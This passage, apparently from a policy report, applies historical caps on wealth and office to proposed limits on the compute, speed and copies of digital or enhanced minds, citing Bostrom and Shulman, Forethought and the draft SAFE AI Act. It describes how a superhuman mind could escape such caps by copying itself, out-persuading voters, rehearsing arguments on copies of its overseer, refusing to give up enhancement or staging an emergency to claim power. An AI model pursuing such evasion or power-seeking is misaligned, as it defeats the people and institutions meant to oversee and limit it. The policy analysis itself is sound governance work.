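Those doubts were largely about the rich leaving. This was Newsom's main argument, and an auto glass technician who voted no told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money, but "I don't believe taxing them out of existence is going to work". The concern about costs was reasonable, but it also assumed that a few hundred people could damage the state's budget if they disliked a law, which is one of the kinds of power that Robeyns wants to limit. Newsom prefers a federal minimum tax on fortunes above $100 million. Americans can escape a state's taxes by moving to Nevada or Florida, but they have to give up their citizenship to escape federal taxes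 fully.

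## What the record suggests for limits on cognitive power

An owner can lose part of a fortune, an estate or a company and remain the same person. A limit on *cognitive power*, the capacity of a mind to plan, discover and persuade, would affect the person much more directly. It would cap the compute (processing capacity), speed, memory or number of copies available to one enhanced or digital person.

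An enhanced person is a human whose abilities go far beyond the normal range because of drugs, implants or a close link with AI. A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer, either an AI or a working copy of a human brain, known as an emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI counts as a person, so proposals to limit such people are speculative. The history is still of some use, because people would probably get around a cap on cognitive power in the same ways they got around earlier limits.

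For a digital mind, speed and copies are largely interchangeable. Suppose it takes *c* units of compute to run one mind at human speed. A woman with *C* units can then run *n* copies of herself at *s* times human speed, as long as

*n* × *s* × *c* ≤ *C*.

If she has enough compute for 100 minds, she can run 100 copies at human speed, ten at ten times that speed, or one at a hundred times. She could get around a ban on copying by speeding up, or a speed limit by making more copies. A ceiling on *C* limits both, but it doesn't account for improvements in *c*. If a better program halves the compute a mind needs, the same ceiling allows twice as much thought.

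*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. At that pace, a compute ceiling that allowed 100 minds this year would allow 10,000 in two years. This is probably an overestimate, because cheaper chips also lower costs and an emulated brain might not improve as quickly as a language model. Still, a ceiling set in units of compute would need frequent revision, unlike a land ceiling set in hectares.

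### Free speech for superhuman minds

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, offer a list of ideas "very tentatively" and without fully endorsing them. One is that freedom of thought, speech and reproduction would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations.

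Campaign finance law limits one use of a fortune without limiting its size, much as the Roman banquet laws limited the dinners that won votes. A superhuman speaker might likewise keep all her abilities but face a limit on how many voters she could talk to before an election. American law is a weak model because it caps gifts to candidates but not gifts to campaigns over ballot measures, such as Sergey Brin's against California's wealth tax. Bostrom and Shulman also list campaign finance laws among the institutions that may need revision, because those laws depend on coordination being hard, and AI could make it easy.

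If each digital mind had a vote, anyone who could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause could outvote everybody else. The California wealth tax lost by about 630,000 votes, so a supporter with that many extra voting copies could have roughly tied the result. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society would have to regulate the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They suggest that minds illegally copied in bulk might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, which would reduce the incentive to make them.

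This would place the burden on the copies, who did not choose how they came into existence. Punishing whoever made them seems fairer but may not always work. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some groups of minds might willingly sacrifice members for a common goal, so the threat of personal punishment would not deter them.

To enforce such rules, officials would need to know what was running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman favour monitoring them, partly to protect digital minds, since an owner could secretly imprison or mistreat one. They imagine a digital mind as the inspector, with full access to a machine. It would report only whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check it. But they warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

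### What happens after a compute cap

*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that its author drafted with an AI model, considers a compute cap in an imaginary society of artificial minds. They are all equally brilliant and free of greed, and they share a limited supply of compute. One uses its share well, gets slightly ahead and uses the lead to acquire more. It can foresee that this will eventually ruin the society, but it has no reason to stop because the others will suffer first. The others therefore have to impose a limit on compute.

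The essay argues that if a society caps compute, the advantage moves to better data, more efficient algorithms, control of the physical machines or, most dangerously, influence over the people who write the rules. It concludes that a society should regulate what people are allowed to gain with compute.

Much of the history supports this prediction of substitution. The Medici controlled Florence while seldom holding office, and Togo's president kept power by moving it to a different post. But the essay overstates the point when it compares power to a fluid that always finds the lowest point, because switching to another kind of power takes time and can fail. Japan's landlords, for example, did not find a new way to dominate their villages after they lost their fields.

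The advice to regulate what compute can buy works best where power is gained through a purchase or payment. A law could bar the largest users of compute from owning the machines their rivals run on, or from funding the agency that sets the cap. Persuasion is harder to regulate this way. Officials can record or forbid a billionaire's payment for an advertisement, but a very persuasive mind only has to talk to people, and the same conversation may give one listener useful advice and manipulate another.

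The essay also predicts that the minds it describes will accept a limit because none of them knows who will come out ahead. That uncertainty exists only at the beginning. When Californians voted on a wealth tax, the billionaires already knew it would apply to them. Agreement should therefore be easier before anyone has a large lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case for negotiating agreements to share power before AI speeds up research.

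### The SAFE AI Act addresses companies

Some American legislators want to limit the growth of AI, but their proposal would apply to companies. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which is not law, would set safety requirements for the laboratories that build the most advanced models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, the latter according to Targeted News Service.

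*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing a model, which presumably include compute. This looks like a power cap, since the quoted wording doesn't require a company to have done wrong. But it would not limit a person who used AI to become far more capable than everyone else. If an advanced model counted as a person, the limit would apply to it only through its developer.

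Hashim and colleagues think the main problem is delay, because most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the total research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human researchers. At that rate, AI research effort would grow 125-fold in 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could, however, order emergency halts almost immediately.

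Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also wants legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Leicht objects that nobody yet knows what pacing AI development would mean in practice (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026).

Limits on cognitive power could reasonably start with companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that people worry too much about whether humans will control AI and too little about who will control those humans. He explores an extreme scenario in which a few companies own much of the world's capacity for mental work and can harm a country by cutting off its access, and he sees competition policy as a critical tool against this. Limits on persons would also have to cover the digital minds they own, since an owner could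 get around a cap by having an obedient digital mind act for them. The cap would therefore have to count the compute that works for someone as well as the compute they run on.

### Old caps and their cognitive counterparts

The comparison with campaign finance comes from Bostrom and Shulman, and the other analogies below are this report's own.

| Older cap | Cognitive counterpart |
|---|---|
| Ostracism | A period without contact with voters or officials |
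| Presidential term limit | Enhancement for a fixed time, then a return to ordinary abilities |
| Land ceiling | A maximum amount of compute or number of copies |
| Wealth tax | Giving up a share of one's compute every year |
| Breakup of a company | Division of a mind that formed when several minds merged |

A law for ostracizing digital minds would have to specify whether exile is measured in calendar time or in the mind's own time. Bostrom and Shulman assume that a mind's experience of time is proportional to its speed. On that assumption, a mind running at a hundred times human speed would experience ten calendar years of exile as a thousand years. If the law counted ten years of the mind's own time instead, the exile would end after about five weeks. Officials could avoid both results by slowing the mind to human speed during its exile.

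They would also have to exile every copy. Cimon's followers had to find a new leader when he left Athens, but a copied politician's followers could turn to another copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, which would let a law treat them as one person. That seems reasonable for a copy made yesterday, but much less so for one that has lived separately for years and disagrees with the rest.

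A time limit on enhancement has a similar problem, because a month at a hundred times human speed gives someone about eight years to plan, and she keeps those plans when the month ends. She might also refuse to give up the enhancement. Dixon and Landau's argument for letting presidents return after a break applies here, since someone who can expect another enhanced period has less reason to resist.

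Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a digital mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. They intend this to protect people from modifications they would regret, but it could also help limit cognitive power by letting the earlier version decide whether an enhanced period should continue. The weakness is that the enhanced self would know her judge extremely well. Bostrom and Shulman note elsewhere that exact copies would let someone search for psychological weaknesses by experiment, so she could test her arguments on copies of the judge first.

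Indian landowners evaded land ceilings by dividing their farms among relatives, and a mind could evade a compute ceiling by copying itself. If the law allows 100 units of compute per person, a mind with 900 units could split into nine copies with 100 each, and none would have a surplus. Counting all the copies together would close this gap. Lawmakers could also apply the limit to holdings on a past date, as Japan did. This would matter even more for compute than for land, because a mind could copy itself between the law's announcement and the day it took effect. If lawmakers promised surplus compute to particular users, those users would have the same reason to report violations that Japanese tenants had.

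A yearly tax on compute would have to be very large to stop anyone's share from growing in absolute terms. A tax of about 6.5 per cent can stop an ordinary fortune from growing, but compute may grow much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing capacity available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Someone whose compute grew that fast would have to give up 60 per cent of it every year. A simpler rule would limit each person to a fixed share of the total, such as a thousandth, so that the limit rose as everyone gained compute. But a person with a secret, more efficient algorithm could still get more cognitive power than others from the same compute. For a similar reason, *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* rejects compute credits that expire, because people would accumulate whatever did not expire.

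Dividing a merged mind might change very little. After the breakup of Standard Oil, Rockefeller still owned a large stake in all the pieces. The halves of a divided mind could share the same memories and goals, and might cooperate without communicating. A rule about conduct, like the 1956 requirement that AT&T license its patents, looks more promising. A very powerful mind could stay whole but be required to publish its algorithms and discoveries, which would help everyone else catch up.

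### When the powerful no longer need allies

Limits on powerful people have often held because those people needed others. Marino Falier's fellow conspirators revealed his plot against the Venetian nobles, and members of Bakili Muluzi's own party helped defeat his attempt to stay in office in Malawi. Someone who can make copies that share her goals needs far fewer allies, and the copies have little reason to betray her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such technology could make despots harder to overthrow. Carvalho has a similar fear about AI and robots, because elites who no longer depend on workers or soldiers have less reason to support democratic institutions. This reduced need for others is the most serious weakness in the analogy, since that need was one of the main reasons older caps worked.

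Cognitive power would also help its holder escape a cap on it. A superhuman mind could look for loopholes itself, without hiring lawyers as landowners and billionaires had to. It could also persuade voters that it needed no limit. The winning campaign for California's Proposition 42 relied on expensive advertising to protect billionaires' shares, and a sufficiently persuasive mind might do as well for much less money. Copies of the mind could form a bloc in any vote, larger than the group that may have turned the last ostracism against Hyperbolus.

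Voters might also act too slowly. A mind growing at the 25-fold yearly rate estimated for all AI systems together would become about 70 per cent more powerful in the two months between the Athenians' two votes on an ostracism. One person's abilities might grow much more slowly. Still, an automatic limit that applied once someone reached a set amount of compute would suit fast growth better than a vote, though like a fixed term it might not cover kinds of power its authors had not foreseen.

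Finally, a mind is part of a person in a way that land is not. A landlord who loses his fields keeps his memories and character, but cutting a digital mind's memory might take some of those away. Refusing someone more compute takes much less from them than removing an ability they have relied on for years, just as barring a president from another term takes less than exile does. Slowing a digital mind also seems milder than shrinking it, since it could still think the same thoughts, though it would fall behind everyone else. Even so, the restriction would burden someone who had done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman argue that AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, and that people could preserve the AIs and compensate them later, once the danger has passed.

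### Counting chips and inspecting minds

In some ways, compute should be easier to measure than wealth, because officials can count chips. A large data centre also needs a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. This advantage applies mainly to digital minds, since officials have no similar way to measure how much a drug has enhanced a human brain.

Keeping track of chips is harder than counting them once. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about the reported diversion of its chips to China through another company. He said he had not known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues. A digital person could also leave a country by sending a copy of themselves abroad, much faster than a billionaire can move. A national ceiling would therefore need support from other countries with spare computers.

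Inspection could improve too. An honest inspector that forgot everything except a violation would intrude less than a human official reading someone's files, although it might have to look inside a person's thoughts. But the mind under inspection might be much cleverer than the people who built the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AI systems that enforce treaties, and suggest that the less capable side could design the system and the more capable side check it. This reduces the risk of hidden functions that the less capable side would miss. A community could design its inspectors in the same way, if it could build one good enough for the job.

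A digital mind also depends on machines and electricity that other people may control, so they could slow it down within seconds. No Athenian or Roman institution had such a direct way to enforce a limit. But the same control would be extremely useful to a tyrant like Periander, so officials who controlled everyone's compute would first need a limit on their own power.

### The cost of holding back able minds

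The best argument against a cognitive cap is that everyone may need what the ablest minds can do. Aristotle thought a city should gladly obey a person of surpassing virtue, and a superhuman scientist might seem to deserve similar freedom. Amodei applies a modern version of this argument to AI development. He supports a slower pace but opposes a pause, because AI promises great benefits in medicine and science and because authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. He runs a company that would lose a great deal from a pause, though that does not make his argument wrong.

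The harm from a cap on compute depends heavily on whether the cap leaves the extra compute idle or gives it to someone else. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and one digital mind could find a cure in two years with all its compute but would need eight years with a quarter of it. Capping the mind at a quarter would lead to three million more deaths if the rest of the compute sat idle. If the rest went to researchers who found the cure in four years, the cap would lead to one million more deaths.

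Other people might sometimes make better use of resources than whoever controls them now. William Burton's refining method, for example, got its funding only after the breakup of Standard Oil. But some problems may need one very powerful mind, and dividing its compute among many weaker ones would not help solve them. Nobody knows how common such problems are.

A community could allow exceptions for medical research or emergencies. But Indian landowners used exemptions for efficient farms to keep their land, and a clever mind would have a strong incentive to describe almost any project as medical research. It might even create an emergency itself. Carvalho retells a television episode in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government a plan to pay off the national debt, knowing that officials will fail to follow it exactly. When the economy collapses, the yogurt demands supreme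 power in return for a rescue. When the Romans suspended their limits on repeat consulships during the war with Hannibal, they could confirm the emergency themselves because his army was in Italy.
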